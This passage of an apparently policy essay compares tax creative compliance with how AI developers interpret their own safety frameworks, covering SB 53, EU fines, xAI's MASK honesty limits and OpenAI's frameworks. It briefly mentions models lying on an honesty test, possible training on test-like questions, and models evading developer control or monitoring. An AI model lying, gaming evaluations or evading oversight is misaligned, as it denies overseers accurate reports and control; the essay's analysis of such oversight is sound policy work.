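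If Gallagher has described xAI's framework correctly, the clause would also settle the company's first MASK case. The framework's limit on lying covered any model, with no exception for coding models, but xAI exempted Grok Code Fast 1 because it was for coding. xAI would therefore have broken its rule even without the clause. The clause would add an outsider to make that finding and a deadline for acting on it.

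The reported score of 49% would not be enough to decide the case of Grok 4.1 Thinking under the clause. The outsider would also need the training records and earlier results, and could find a breach if these showed that xAI had trained the model on questions very like those in the test. Applying the clause would not establish whether 50% was a sensible limit.

Separate documents are the hardest case. SB 53 would not stop OpenAI from leaving the clause out of its binding framework. If the clause were included, the outsider could cite the voluntary Preparedness Framework as evidence of what OpenAI itself considers "appropriate" safeguards for a model in the top cyber tier, which would make that word less vague. But the clause covers the *use* of models, so it would not make the voluntary promise to halt *development* legally binding. Only a legislature could require the binding document to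 contain that promise.

### Would developers just promise less?

A company that has to live up to its stated purpose may state a weaker one. This is a serious objection because developers already keep some of their more demanding promises out of the binding documents. It applies to every device that relies on the developer's own words, including the illustrative clause. Companies might also publish fewer explanations, leaving outsiders with less evidence of what a rule was for.

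The best answer is for the state to supply the purpose and a minimum set of commitments, as in Braithwaite's original scheme for enforced self-regulation. California may be moving in this direction. In November 2026, a state report recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It also recommended giving the state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

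Minimum standards would bring back the problems of rules written by the state, including thresholds that companies can stay just below. But they would limit how little a developer could promise, and the developer could still write more detailed rules for its own systems.

### Are the penalties too small?

Suppose a convenient reading lets a company release a model a month earlier, and the month is worth $100 million. Even if California always sued and always won, a single $1 million penalty would leave the company $99 million better off. A fine that small matters mainly because of the publicity and the court's finding.

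The EU can impose much larger fines. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models that breaks its duties up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission gained this power only in August 2026, so it is too early to know how willing it is to use it.

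Removing the benefit a company gains from avoidance may work better than increasing the fine. Britain's anti-abuse rule first cancels the tax advantage, and any penalty is extra. The illustrative clause similarly requires the company to apply the missing safeguard or stop using the model. Stopping for two weeks could cost more than the largest fine in SB 53. AB 1 would let California's Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders, which could have a similar effect in serious cases.

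### Can anyone apply these tests while the science is unsettled?

Nobody can yet measure whether a model would evade its developer's control as confidently as a tax court can usually establish how much money a taxpayer gained. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) calls the policy version of this problem an "evidence dilemma": acting early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The paper presents SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws, because companies disclose what they do and public bodies check it.

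This is a good reason to begin with the devices that depend least on the science. An outsider does not need a reliable test of autonomy to see whether a company published its reading in time or weakened a limit after testing had started. Cumulative comparisons need only a consistent test, which can be crude. The outsider's test and a general anti-avoidance principle depend much more on the science, and an outsider who lacks good evidence may defer to the company.

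Even when the science is unsettled, a developer still has to choose which error to risk. A framework could at least require the developer to apply the same standard of proof to all dangerous capabilities, or to publish a reason for any difference. OpenAI did not apply a single standard to GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Changing the attitude

McBarnet ends her study by doubting that any of these devices can work alone. Advisers who treat the law as material to work on will treat an anti-avoidance rule the same way, as British companies did with the broader definition of a subsidiary. She concludes that people, including the lawyers and accountants who design the schemes, need to accept a law's policy, and not just its words, as the measure of compliance. She admits that this change is "itself problematic in many ways".

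The tax authorities McBarnet studied tried to encourage a better attitude by connecting tax with what it pays for. Australia's Tax Office talked about schools, health care and roads, and the Inland Revenue planned to promote paying tax as a "badge of good citizenship". McBarnet objected that an appeal to comply is not enough, because creative taxpayers already claim to be complying.

AI companies have an advantage here because many of the people who work on safety frameworks believe in the risks, while few tax advisers worry about the Treasury's revenue. Mowshowitz reports that Jason Wolfe and Leo Gao of OpenAI welcomed both bills introduced on 7 December, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called them urgent and hoped Google would support them. These were personal views, not the companies' official positions, but all three people publicly supported stricter rules for their employers.

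Staff attitudes toward a framework will matter more if staff can affect decisions. SB 53 requires large developers to let relevant staff raise concerns anonymously and to update them monthly on the investigation of those concerns. Signatories of the EU Code commit to keeping risk management staff independent and giving them incentives to estimate risk correctly. A company could avoid linking the bonus of the person who interprets its framework to release dates. It could also publish how often that person decides doubtful questions against the company.

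Conviction can also make creative compliance easier to justify. People who believe their company is the most careful may conclude that a delay would make the world less safe by helping a rival. They can then read a safeguard narrowly and sincerely believe they are serving its purpose, whereas a tax adviser knows that the Treasury will lose money. This is another reason to give each safeguard a narrow purpose, such as stopping a model from getting around the company's monitoring. A manager may sincerely think an early release is good for the world, but will find it harder to argue that it improves the monitoring.
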